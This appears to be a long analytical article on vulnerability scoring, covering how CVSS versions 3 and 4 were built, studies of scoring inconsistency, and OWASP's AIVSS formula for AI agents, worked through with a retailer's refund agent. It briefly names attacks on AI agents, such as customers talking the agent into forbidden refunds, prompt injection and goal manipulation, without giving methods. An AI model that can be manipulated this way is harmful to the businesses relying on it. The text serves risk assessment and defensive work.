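The other 2,430 combinations with a score above zero remain untested. Each is rare, but together they account for about one vulnerability in ten. The study also checks the formula only against expert opinion, not against data on real attacks.

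### Version 4 ranks first and scores later

Version 4, which FIRST released in November 2023, has no formula like the one above. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* describes six steps.

CVSS version 4 allows about 15 million combinations of input values when the optional inputs about threats and the user's own systems are included. Sorting them all would take roughly 360 million comparisons, or more than a century of non-stop work at ten seconds each. The group therefore divided the combinations into 270 sets and treated the members of each set as roughly equal. Sorting 270 sets takes only about 2,200 comparisons, or about six hours at the same pace.

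CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* gives one of the six grouping rules that together produce the 270 sets. It sorts the 36 combinations of how an attacker reaches the system, what privileges the attack needs, and whether a user has to do something into three levels. An attack is in the top level if it works over a network, needs no privileges, and requires no user action. It is in the bottom level if it needs physical access or meets none of those three conditions. All other attacks are in the middle level, so a network attack that needs administrator rights is grouped with one that needs no rights but requires a user to click on a link.

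**Comparing.** Experts looked at pairs of sets and decided which was more severe.

The group turned these decisions into a ranking with Elo, the system that ranks chess players. Each set has points and "wins" a comparison if an expert judges it more severe. If A has R_A points and B has R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance. After each comparison, K × (1 − the winner's predicted chance of winning) points move from the loser to the winner, where K is a constant that the analyst chooses. A surprising result therefore moves more points than an expected one.

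Here is an example with three sets that start at 1,500 points, and K = 32:

| Expert's decision | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| A is worse than B | 1,516 | 1,484 | 1,500 |
| B is worse than C | 1,516 | 1,501 | 1,483 |
| A is worse than C | 1,530 | 1,501 | 1,469 |
| B is worse than A | 1,513 | 1,518 | 1,469 |

In the first row, each set has a 50% chance of winning, so A gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points from B. In the last row, B wins with only a 46% chance, so it gains 17 points from A.

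A and B have identical records, since each beat the other once and beat C once, but B leads by five points because its win over A came last. An analyst can avoid this by running the comparisons in many orders and averaging the results. FIRST acknowledges that such settings matter, but reports that the group's choices converged on similar values and considers the ranking stable.

A bigger problem is that Elo points measure how much experts agree, not how much severity differs. Suppose one flaw exposes 1,001 customer records and another exposes 1,000. Every expert will call the first worse, so with enough comparisons the gap in points will become very large. If half the experts think a data leak is far worse than a shutdown and the other half think the reverse, the gap will be close to zero, although everyone believes the two differ a lot.

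**Setting boundaries.** The group wanted to keep version 3's severity levels, so it asked its 30 or more members to mark the three boundaries between "critical", "high", "medium" and "low" in the ranking. Five did, and the group set each boundary at the average of their choices. These choices have large effects because many organisations act on the level rather than the exact score. For instance, merchants that process credit cards have to show that their systems have no vulnerability with a score of 4.0 or more, which is where "medium" begins. FIRST's account doesn't include the five members' individual choices, so readers can't tell how closely they agreed.

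Each level has a fixed number of scores: 11 for "critical" (9.0 to 10.0), 20 for "high", 30 for "medium" and 39 for "low". If a level has more sets than scores, a clustering algorithm merges the sets with the most similar Elo points until they fit. For example, to fit sets with 1,500, 1,510, 1,600, 1,620 and 1,800 points into three scores, it would merge the first two and then the next two. If the three resulting clusters take consecutive scores, they are all 0.1 apart, although the third is much further from the second in Elo points than the second is from the first. The group did this separately for each level, so a step of 0.1 can represent a different gap in Elo points among critical flaws than among medium ones.

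The group wanted every change in an input to change the score by at least 0.1, so it added small adjustments within each set, based on the known order of the answers. For example, an attack over the internet is always worse than one that needs physical access. The adjustments are meant to be no larger than the uncertainty in the ranking. The experts never compared combinations within a set, so a difference of 0.1 between two flaws may come entirely from these adjustments.

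Version 4 is easier to defend than version 3 in one respect. Experts' comparisons cover every set of combinations, whereas version 3's formula extended judgements about a small sample to all the others. But this advantage depends on the grouping rules, because comparisons between sets can't reveal large differences in severity within a set.

### Two people, one flaw, different scores

The scores also depend on who fills in the form. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to each assess four of eight common vulnerabilities with version 3.1. The researchers chose types of flaw that experienced users said often caused arguments.

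One was a flaw in the Chrome browser that an attacker could exploit with a specially prepared PDF. About 70% of participants said that the attack came over the network, and 30% said it was local, because the malicious file runs on the victim's own computer. On scope, about 60% said that the damage stayed within the component and 40% said that it spread. If people agree on the other six inputs, the formula gives four different scores:

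| | Damage stays within the component | Damage spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 8.8 (high) | 9.6 (critical) |
| Local attack | 7.8 (high) | 8.6 (high) |

The official score is 8.8. The range of 1.8 points is about 14 times the average distance of 0.13 between the formula and its maintainers' ranking. Better weights would hardly reduce the error for flaws like this one, because it comes mainly from people understanding the questions differently.

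Participants agreed least about scope. They split close to 60–40 on all five vulnerabilities where the researchers examined it, which is barely more agreement than random answers would produce. One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope would get you "10 coin tosses". Another admitted to choosing "physical" as the attack vector for a minor flaw just to get a low score. If people pick a score first and then choose answers to produce it, the result is still their first impression, but the form makes it look more rigorous.

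Nine months later, 59 of the participants assessed two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed, which is consistent with 68% of people changing at least one of their two. The rate is probably lower for everyday flaws, since the researchers had deliberately picked cases that people had rated inconsistently. Two of the four cases in the follow-up were also weaknesses that some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities, but ratings of the other two changed almost as often (25 of 59).

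Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people chose the official answer. People who used the documentation during assessments did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

Version 4 changes some of the questions that survey participants had disagreed on. It replaces scope with separate questions about damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. Participants had also disagreed about whether a user "interacts" with an attack just by visiting an infected page. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) now separates passive interaction, which includes most such visits, from active interaction, such as dismissing a security warning. These changes look sensible, but someone would have to repeat the survey to find out whether they make people more consistent.

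Before debating weights, the retailer can run a small version of this test by having two employees independently fill in the form for the same 20 agents. If they disagree about whether an agent has a spending limit, perhaps because a supervisor can override it, the retailer should rewrite the question.

### The Spring critique and the maintainers' reply

Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the best-known critique of CVSS in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) and *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021). Their main objections were that organisations use the base score as if it measured risk, although it leaves out threats and local conditions; that the score ignores context, such as whether a flaw in a medical device could kill someone; and that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

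The last objection is that CVSS does arithmetic on ordinal rankings, which Spring and his colleagues compared to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". "Local" ranks as less severe than "adjacent", which means an attack from the same local network, but the size of the difference is not defined. Version 3 nevertheless assigns them 0.55 and 0.62, then multiplies these values by numbers for unrelated properties, such as the difficulty of the attack.

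Art Manion, who co-wrote the critique and contributed to CVSS, had described the method a year earlier in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017). He wrote that experts rank severity and "then create math to fit". His example was Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from the memory of web servers. It scored 5.0 in version 2 and 7.5 in version 3 because the maintainers had changed the questions and the weights.

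The maintainers largely agree with the first objection. Like the National Vulnerability Database, FIRST says the base score measures severity, not risk. Organisations are supposed to add information about threats and their own systems, and FIRST considers the resulting score "much closer" to risk. Version 4 also has labels that show what went into a score. CVSS-B includes only the base inputs, while CVSS-BTE includes all three groups.

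The additional inputs can make a large difference. In Manion's figures for version 2 scores from CERT/CC, the security centre where he worked, 47% of vulnerabilities were rated high on base inputs alone, but only 8% were when the threat and environmental inputs were included. Yet in the survey by Wunder and colleagues, only 55% of participants used the optional scores at work, while 56% used CVSS in risk assessments. The reply is correct about what the base score means, but many people evidently use it for something else, and a 0 to 10 score with the label "critical" encourages them to do so.

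The reply also doesn't address the arithmetic, although Mell and colleagues, including Spring himself, do. They agree that calculations of this kind are invalid in most cases, but argue that the formula is acceptable if people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities. In that case only the order needs to be right, and their test suggests that it mostly is for common flaws.

This defence is reasonable, but it rules out many of the ways people use scores. Suppose one server has five flaws that each score 4.0 and another has two that each score 9.8. A program that adds up the scores would rank the first server as the greater risk, by 20 to 19.6. Nothing in how either version was built supports the assumption that five medium flaws are as bad as two critical ones. Averages have the same problem, and so does any new score that adds to or multiplies a CVSS score, as OWASP's AIVSS does for AI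 agents.

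## Scoring an AI agent with OWASP's AIVSS

AIVSS, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the affected agent can do. The reasoning is that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent that can read data, interpret it and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool.

TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) dates version 0.5 to 30 July 2025. Project lead Ken Huang announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that the project planned to release version 1.0 in 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December, so 0.8 is probably still the latest.

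### The formula

An assessor rates the agent on ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and adds them up. The rest is two lines of arithmetic:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier
- Score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor, rounded to one decimal place

The CVSS score must come from version 4. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. The defaults are 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1.00 for the mitigation factor.

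| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud servers |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and searches | Natural-language prompts directly drive actions |
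| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Follows fixed rules | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies a lot, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full record of its decisions | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Can take on other roles as it runs |
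| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in complex groups of agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

Suppose any customer with an account can talk the retailer's agent into a refund that the rules forbid. A flaw this easy to exploit over the internet that causes only a limited loss of integrity has a CVSS score of 5.3. The agent gets one point each for paying without a clerk's approval and taking instructions in ordinary language, half a point each for its tools, context, non-determinism, opacity and memory, and nothing for the other three factors. The sum is 4.5, so the uplift is 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 2.05, which raises the score from 5.3 to 7.4, or "high".

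The agent would score 7.4 whether it handled a hundred conversations a month or a million, and whether the trick worked once in ten attempts or once in 10,000. Likelihood enters the formula only through the threat multiplier and, loosely, through some of the ratings, so the result is closer to a severity score than to an estimate of risk.

### Ten examples, seven of them critical

OWASP publishes a worked example for each of its ten core risks for agents, all using the default multipliers. The last column shows how OWASP scored the same risks in version 0.5.

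| Risk | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.8 | Version 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
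| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

On CVSS alone, three of the ten are critical, three are high, three are medium and one is low. With AIVSS 0.8, seven are critical and three are high.

The scores cluster near 10 because the uplift removes a fixed share of the distance between the CVSS score and 10. With a factor sum of 7.5 and the default multiplier, that share is 73%, so every AIVSS score falls between 7.3 and 10, and every flaw in the agent is rated at least "high". Even a flaw with no impact, which would have a CVSS score of 0, would get an AIVSS score of 7.3, because the formula makes no exception for it. Seven of the ten examples have a factor sum of 7.5 or more.

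When a flaw's CVSS score is already near 10, the agent's features add little to its AIVSS score. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 gets an AIVSS score of 9.4 in an agent with none of the ten features and 10.0 in an agent with all of them. A team deciding whether to add human approval to an agent with such a severe flaw would learn almost nothing from the change in score.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. It tells users not to average them, and to treat any two scores in the same severity level as equal, so 9.4 and 9.7 both mean "critical". This is good advice, but following it leaves seven of the ten risks tied for first place and makes the level boundaries very important. The goal-manipulation example, for instance, scores 7.08 before rounding, just enough for "high".

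The manual also claims that the uplift can significantly reorder flaws compared with CVSS, but in its examples only one of the 45 pairs among the ten risks changes order (cascading failures overtake identity impersonation). For flaws in a single agent, with one set of ratings and the same multipliers, the order can't change, because a higher CVSS score always gives a higher AIVSS score. The ten factors can change priorities only between agents, or if the assessor rates the factors separately for each flaw.

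### What the ratings describe

The examples do rate them separately. The rubric's ratings are meant to describe what the agent can do, but the supply-chain example gives zero for language because the attack works through code, even though the agent may well take instructions in natural language. In the impersonation example, a criminal uses a deepfake agent to extort money from a chief executive, and the ratings describe the criminal's agent, so a company can't lower that score by restricting its own agents. The untraceability example gives half a point for persistence because the gaps in the log persist, although that factor is supposed to measure the agent's memory.

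Some of these readings change the result. The goal-manipulation example gives the agent a full point for self-modification because an attacker can gradually shift its goal. Under the rubric, an agent gets a full point only if it can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code. Half a point seems closer to the rubric, and it would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7, which is "medium". If the designers' own example can be scored two ways, two employees at the retailer will probably disagree too.

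### How version 0.5 produced lower scores

Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. None of the ten examples was rated critical. The method could score a severe flaw far too low if the agent had few of the ten features. The supply-chain example, in which an attacker takes over the whole machine, scored 5.0. Version 0.8 fixes this by never letting the uplift lower a score.

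The ratings also changed. The average factor sum rose from 5.55 to 7.65, although most of the scenarios stayed much the same. The sum for the supply-chain example rose from 1.0 to 6.5. The older manual had explained the low figure by noting that the agent was merely the victim of an ordinary software attack. With the old ratings, the new formula would have made five of the ten examples critical, and the new ratings made two more critical. Part of the change in ratings comes from a revised list of factors, which replaces "goal-driven planning" with "language", but most of the changes are in factors that appear on both lists.

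Anyone comparing published AIVSS scores therefore needs to know which version produced them. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used version 0.5 to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight reached "high" in at least one of the paper's five ways of deploying the protocol. Many more might do so under version 0.8, which gives a threat with a CVSS score of 7.0 and a factor sum of 7 a score of 9.0 (critical), up from 6.8 (medium) under version 0.5.

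Aviv and colleagues also built working attacks that covered all eight of these threats, which is good evidence that the threats are real. Someone would have to try just as hard to carry out the other 40 to find out whether the score separates dangerous threats from harmless ones.

### The threat multiplier and the mitigation factor

In the goal-manipulation example, an attacker slowly steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, so the distance to 10 is 7.9, and the factor sum is 6.5. With the default multiplier, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 and the score is 7.1. If nobody knows of an exploit, the multiplier is 0.50, the uplift is 2.57 and the score is 4.7.

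The same change lowers the score for tool misuse, a severe flaw, only from 9.9 to 9.7, because the multiplier applies to the uplift and not to the CVSS score. Evidence of real attacks therefore changes the score most for the flaws with the least technical severity, which seems backwards. If the multiplier were 0.50 for all ten examples, four would be critical instead of seven.

OWASP defends the high default by arguing that many attacks on agents are just text. An attacker can copy them without any programming, and AI tools can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. This is a reasonable argument for treating a demonstrated exploit almost like an active attack. But it doesn't justify leaving the default in place when nobody has found an exploit, because the default assumes that one exists.

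Strong mitigation lowers the tool-misuse example's score from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its CVSS score of 9.4, although the manual describes the CVSS score as the baseline floor. The multiplier for strong mitigation is 0.67, so a flaw in a strongly protected agent can score at most 6.7, which is "medium". With partial protection, the maximum is 8.3, so no flaw can be rated critical.

A score below the CVSS baseline can be reasonable, because a good control can make a severe flaw nearly harmless. But the manual sets the factor's minimum at 0.67 because agents behave unpredictably and no protection can remove the risk this adds. That reason concerns the uplift, yet the factor also reduces the CVSS part. If the factor applied to the uplift alone, tool misuse would score 9.8.

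The factor is also the same for every strong control. If the refund agent's spending limit counts as strong, the agent's score falls from 7.4 to 4.9, whether the limit fails once in 100 attempts or once in 10,000. The company could have measured that difference, but the form has nowhere to record it.

Some controls can lower the score twice. Suppose the retailer requires a clerk to approve every refund. Autonomy drops from 1 to 0, which lowers the score from 7.4 to 6.9. If the assessor treats the approval as strong mitigation instead, the score is 4.9, and with both adjustments it is 4.6. The manual has no rule against applying both, so the same control can leave the agent just below "high" or near the bottom of "medium".

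### Numbers that rest on judgement

| Number | Basis that OWASP gives |
|---|---|
| CVSS base score | Experts' comparisons of groups of flaws |
| Ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 | The assessor's judgement, guided by the rubric |
| Equal weight for all ten factors | None |
| Threat multiplier of 0.97 | Attackers can quickly turn a demonstration into an attack |
| Threat multiplier of 0.50 | None (version 0.5 suggested 0.91) |
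| Mitigation factor of 0.67 | The designers' consensus |
| Mitigation factor of 0.83 | None, though it is about halfway between the other two |
| Boundaries between severity levels | Copied from CVSS for consistency |

None of these numbers comes from incident data. OWASP calls 0.67 a "provisional anchor" and intends to adjust it once organisations report how well their protections work. It states no such plan for the threat multiplier, which can matter more, as the goal-manipulation example shows. The boundaries are also an odd choice, because OWASP's manual says that AIVSS scores are not directly comparable to CVSS scores. Three of the ten examples pass 9.0 on one scale and seven pass it on the other, so that boundary doesn't mean the same thing on both.

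Any score for systems this new has to rely on judgement, and the manual describes the result as one input among many. It also suggests that the decimals reflect the "mathematical rigour" of the calculation, which is harder to accept because the calculation, though exact, uses rough guesses as inputs.

### Overlapping factors and equal weights

Several factors tend to rise together. If the retailer lets its agent delegate work to other agents, the multi-agent rating goes up, and the identity and opacity ratings probably do too, because those agents act under borrowed permissions and leave scattered logs. That one design decision can add two or three points to the sum. Non-determinism and opacity also apply to almost any agent built on a language model. All ten published examples have a full point for opacity, so it raises all their scores without helping to tell them apart.

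This overlap distorts the level of the scores more than their order. Dawes's results suggest that equal weights rank cases well when the inputs are positively correlated, provided that each input raises the risk. Some of the ten may not always do so. The formula counts access to context and non-determinism only as dangers, but either may also help an agent resist deception. An agent that sees a customer's refund history may be better at spotting a lie. A non-deterministic agent may resist a trick that worked yesterday, while the same trick will work on a deterministic agent every time.

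As with the retailer's four-question form, a single missing feature cannot rule out a harm under this formula. The assistant in the goal-manipulation example scores "high" even though it has no tools relevant to the attack and can only give bad answers.

A table in the manual lists autonomy, tools and language as the most influential factors for tool misuse, and persistence, context and opacity for memory manipulation. The formula does not use this table. It gives an agent's ability to rewrite its own code the same weight as its use of plain English, whatever the flaw.

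OWASP's practical advice is better than its formula. If the uplift is larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for instance by limiting its tools or shortening its memory, instead of concentrating on a patch. This makes sense for prompt injection (hidden or deceptive instructions in the text an agent reads), which is hard to patch. But OWASP also says in its manual that a patch alone won't materially lower the AIVSS score, which is a result of how the formula calculates the score. If a patch cut the CVSS score of the goal-manipulation flaw from 2.1 to 0, the AIVSS score would still be 6.3.

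### The contributor survey

In December 2025 the project asked expert contributors to rank the ten risks by severity. OWASP's account describes the order but doesn't give the number of people who answered or the average for each risk.

| Position in the survey | Risk | Position in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Access control violation | 2 |
| Close behind | Interaction with critical systems | 7 |
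| Close behind | Goal and instruction manipulation | 10 |
| Upper middle | Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 4 |
| Upper middle | Tool misuse | 1 |
| Upper middle | Memory and context manipulation | 6 |
| Middle | Supply chain | 8 |
| Middle | Identity impersonation | 5 |
| Lower | Untraceability | 9 |
| Lower | Cascading failures | 3 |

The manual says it lists the risks in descending order of severity as experts assessed it, but its order is barely correlated with the survey's. If risks in the same group share a rank, the correlation is about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The correlation between the survey and the version 0.8 scores is about 0.03. Goal manipulation, one of the contributors' top three concerns, has the lowest score.

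The mismatch arises partly because the contributors ranked whole categories, while each score applies to a single scenario. The scenario for goal manipulation is mild, and one in which an attacker redirects an agent that controls a bank's payments would score much higher. This makes the mismatch weaker evidence against the formula, but it also means that the ten example scores can't be used to rank the ten categories.

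The survey's respondents were contributors to the project, although the manual calls the survey an "external validation signal". Even with outside respondents, the survey couldn't have validated the scores, because it compares opinions with other opinions, not incidents. At most it could have shown that the scores match what specialists believe, and it came close to showing the opposite. The agreement between scores and ranking in version 0.5 is no better as evidence, because OWASP wrote there that it had "adjusted" the factor sums "to align with the specified risk ranking".

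OWASP also reports that the averages for the ten risks covered only 31% of the possible range. It concludes that the risks are tightly connected and that this justifies a weighted score with many factors (though the formula weights all the factors equally). Strong disagreement between experts is a simpler explanation, since it can also produce nearly equal results, as with the Elo points in CVSS.

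Knowing the number of respondents would help settle this. If ten people ranked the risks at random, the averages would typically cover about a third of the range, close to the reported 31%. With 100 people ranking at random, they would cover only about a tenth, so a spread of 31% would be clear evidence of some shared opinion.

### A hazard score from 1 to 64

The chip maker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, uses a different formula for its own products. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, multiply three terms:

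Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and the other four inputs are each 0.5, 1 or 2, so scores range from 1 to 64. Unlike AIVSS, this formula includes an explicit estimate of how often the harm occurs, and it gives a higher score to hazards that are hard to notice.

The score leaves out the size of the harm. Its second term is called "severity" but measures only how long the harm lasts and how fast it arrives. Suppose the refund agent very rarely makes an unauthorised payment (1), the loss is permanent and immediate (2 + 2), and the payments are hard to detect and occur at random (1 + 2). The score is 12 whether each payment is $40 or $40,000.

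Controls work more sensibly here than in AIVSS because engineers must name the input each one changes. In an example about disinformation, blocking toxic prompts reduces frequency, rate limits slow the onset, and a watermark makes the output easier to detect. Together they lower the score from 49 to 5. But no combination of the permitted values gives 49, and the closest score is 48. For these three controls to lower 48 to 5, blocking prompts would have to cut frequency from the highest level to the lowest. The example comes from a template, so the numbers may be placeholders.

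Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact score for a single risk offers little insight, and use the scores to compare models and types of risk. Even those comparisons depend on arbitrary steps. For example, a permanent harm scores 2.5 times as much as a transient one if both arrive gradually, but only 1.6 times as much if both arrive instantly.

Before this detailed scoring, NVIDIA rates each product's use, capabilities and autonomy on five levels, and the product gets the highest of the three. Retail is in the lowest level for use, but an agent that acts without a user's approval is in the highest for autonomy, so the refund agent would need a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee. Taking the maximum avoids one weakness of a sum, which can stay low when one answer is dangerous and the rest are harmless, but it also puts a refund agent in the same level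 as a frontier model.

### Estimating the effect of a change from logs

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) does not use points. It extends Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk to the narrower question of how much a company can establish from existing logs about the harm that will follow if it changes an agent that is already running.

Suppose the retailer wants to halve the agent's spending limit and has complete logs of 10,000 conversations. It goes through each log and stops at the first point where the new limit would have made a difference.

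The new limit would have changed nothing in 9,400 conversations, so the company can read their outcomes from the log. Suppose three of them include an unauthorised payment. In the other 600, the new limit would have blocked a refund. If a blocked refund ends the conversation, the company only has to decide how to count that ending and check whether any harm came before it. That check is possible only if the company logged when each harm occurred, not just whether one did.

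If the agent can try again after a refusal, perhaps by splitting the refund into smaller payments, the log doesn't contain what would have happened next. Anywhere from none to all of the 600 conversations might have ended in an unauthorised payment, so the overall share could be anywhere from 0.03% to 6.03%. The company can narrow this range by restarting some of the 600 from saved copies of the agent's state. If it reruns 200 at random and finds no unauthorised payment, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% for the 600, and the upper end of the overall range drops to about 0.12%.

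Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on an agent that typed commands in an isolated computer environment. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two controls that let the agent retry. Rerunning only the blocked runs led to the same decisions as live tests, with about half as many calls to the agent.

The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't behave differently because it knows about the new control. The first assumption would fail if customers learned the new limit and asked for smaller refunds. But the method produces a probability of harm, which the company can later compare with what happens, and it identifies the extra evidence needed where the logs are insufficient. Under AIVSS, tightening the limit might lower the agent's mitigation factor from 0.83 to 0.67 and its score from 6.1 to 4.9, but no later count of incidents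 could show whether 4.9 was right. The practical advantage of AIVSS is that a company can fill in the form before the agent's first conversation, when there are no logs to replay.

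## Making decisions with a score that has not been validated

The retailer's agent scores 7.4 on AIVSS. Nobody knows how often agents with that score make unauthorised payments, but a manager still has to decide whether to launch this one. Many companies would set a threshold, for example by blocking any agent that scores 7.0 ("high") or more.

Merchants that take card payments online already follow a rule like this. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024), an approved company must scan their internet-facing systems at least once every three months. A merchant fails if any flaw scores 4.0 or more on CVSS, and must then fix the flaws and repeat the scan until it passes.

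The rule is hard to dispute because the merchant doesn't choose the scores. The scanning company Qualys explains in *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status* that it takes them from the US national database and assigns its own only to flaws without an entry in the public catalogue. But the scores still depend on someone's judgement. In version 3 of CVSS, a flaw that leaks a little data to anyone on the internet scores 5.3 if the analyst considers the attack simple and 3.7 if the analyst considers it complex, and that choice determines whether every merchant with the flaw fails.

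The threshold also needs exceptions, because CVSS measures severity in general, while the rule is about one particular harm. A flaw that lets anyone crash a web shop, without reading or changing data, can score 7.5. The PCI Security Standards Council, in its *Frequently Asked Question* (2012), tells scanning companies not to fail merchants for such flaws, because a crash doesn't expose card data. Young explains in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a presentation for the council, that merchants can rank flaws in their internal systems themselves, according to their circumstances.

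### Release gates for agents

OWASP's AIVSS manual proposes a less strict release gate, in which a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff uses the AIVSS score and its own judgement to classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk. The class determines how much testing the agent needs before release and whether a senior board has to approve it.

The manual doesn't specify which scores belong in which class. It does tell users to act on differences that cross a severity boundary, such as 6.8 and 7.2, so many companies will probably base the class on the severity level. Small differences in judgement can then change the decision. For the refund agent, changing one of the ten factors by half a point moves the score by about 0.23. If an assessor rates two factors half a point lower, the score drops from 7.4 to 6.9, which is "medium".

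This can easily happen by accident. Suppose each rating has a 15% chance of being half a point lower and a 15% chance of being half a point higher, as far as the scale allows. About one assessor in eight would then rate the agent "medium". If the team asks three assessors and submits the lowest score, it has about a one in three chance of getting a "medium".

People also learn which answers pass. The easiest way to get the refund agent below 7.0 is to claim "partial" mitigation, which lowers its score to 6.1. OWASP's definition of partial mitigation includes incomplete or untested safeguards, so almost any spending limit qualifies. After a few rounds, most teams will know this, and their agents will pass without becoming any safer. The score will then be worse at telling agents apart than it was before the company introduced the threshold.

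The retailer can reduce the problem by having someone outside the launch team fill in the form and give evidence for each rating. It should also plot the scores of all its agents. If many score 6.8 or 6.9 and hardly any score 7.0 or 7.1, people are probably adjusting their answers to pass.

### Decision trees without a score

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), from Carnegie Mellon University, uses decision trees to turn answers about a software flaw directly into an action. The tree for organisations that install software patches has four questions: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much harm the attack would do. Each of the 72 combinations of answers leads to one of four actions, from deferring the patch to installing it immediately.

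CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* uses the same kind of table to reproduce the severity levels of CVSS version 4 without calculating a score. It argues that most organisations convert the score into a level anyway, and that people often misuse the score.

A tree for the retailer's agents could look like this:

| Can it pay without a clerk? | Does it have a tested spending limit? | Who can use it? | Decision |
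|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Anyone | Launch |
| Yes | Yes | Known customers | Launch, and audit a sample of refunds every week |
| Yes | Yes | Anyone | Launch for 5% of conversations |
| Yes | No | Known customers | Launch, but clerks approve refunds above $50 |
| Yes | No | Anyone | Don't launch |

Managers and specialists build the tree by agreeing on an action for every combination of answers. They should then check it for contradictions, where one agent gets a milder decision than another despite being at least as dangerous on every question.

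Unlike a sum of points, the tree can let one answer decide the result, so an agent that can't pay always passes. A manager who disagrees with a decision can point to a row instead of arguing about weights. Cheating is also harder to excuse, because a team would have to falsely claim that it tested a limit. But the rows are still based on judgement, and nobody has checked them against incidents.

Decision trees also work only with a few questions. AIVSS has ten factors with three levels each, so a full table would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rows. OWASP is working on an SSVC approach for agents and intends people to use it alongside AIVSS severity levels.

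### Checking whether the weights matter

A company that prefers points can test whether its decisions depend on the exact weights. Suppose the retailer has three other agents that can all pay without a clerk's approval. The table uses the panel's earlier factors of 10 for a missing spending limit and 3 for public access, along with a factor of 3 for reading uploaded documents.

| Agent | Risk factors | Combined multiplier |
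|---|---|---|
| Supplier agent | No spending limit | 10 |
| Gift-card agent | Public access, reads documents | 9 |
| Travel agent | No spending limit, public access | 30 |

The experts aren't sure of these figures. Asked for ranges, they say that a missing limit could multiply the rate by 3 to 30, and that each of the other two factors could multiply it by 2 to 5. A computer can draw a value from each range thousands of times and rank the agents after every draw. If it draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, the supplier agent is riskier than the gift-card agent in 48% of draws, so the retailer can't use the form to decide which of the two is riskier. The travel agent is riskier than the gift-card agent in 94% of draws, so the retailer can be fairly confident in that ranking, provided the ranges are sensible.

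The same method works for a threshold. If an agent fails in nearly every draw, there is no point in debating the weights. If it fails in half of them, the retailer should collect more evidence, starting with the factor that has the widest range. Here that factor is the spending limit, which staged conversations could test directly. The method cannot reveal a risk factor that the form leaves out.

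### Launching in stages

The retailer can also launch a new agent on a small scale and expand as clean conversations accumulate. It needs a limit on each payment and a budget for losses at each stage. Using the rule of three, the next stage after n clean conversations can have this many conversations:

budget × n / (3 × largest payment)

With a budget of $900 and a limit of $60 per refund, each stage can be five times as large as all the earlier ones combined.

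| Stage | Conversations | Upper bound on the rate at the start | Expected loss at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
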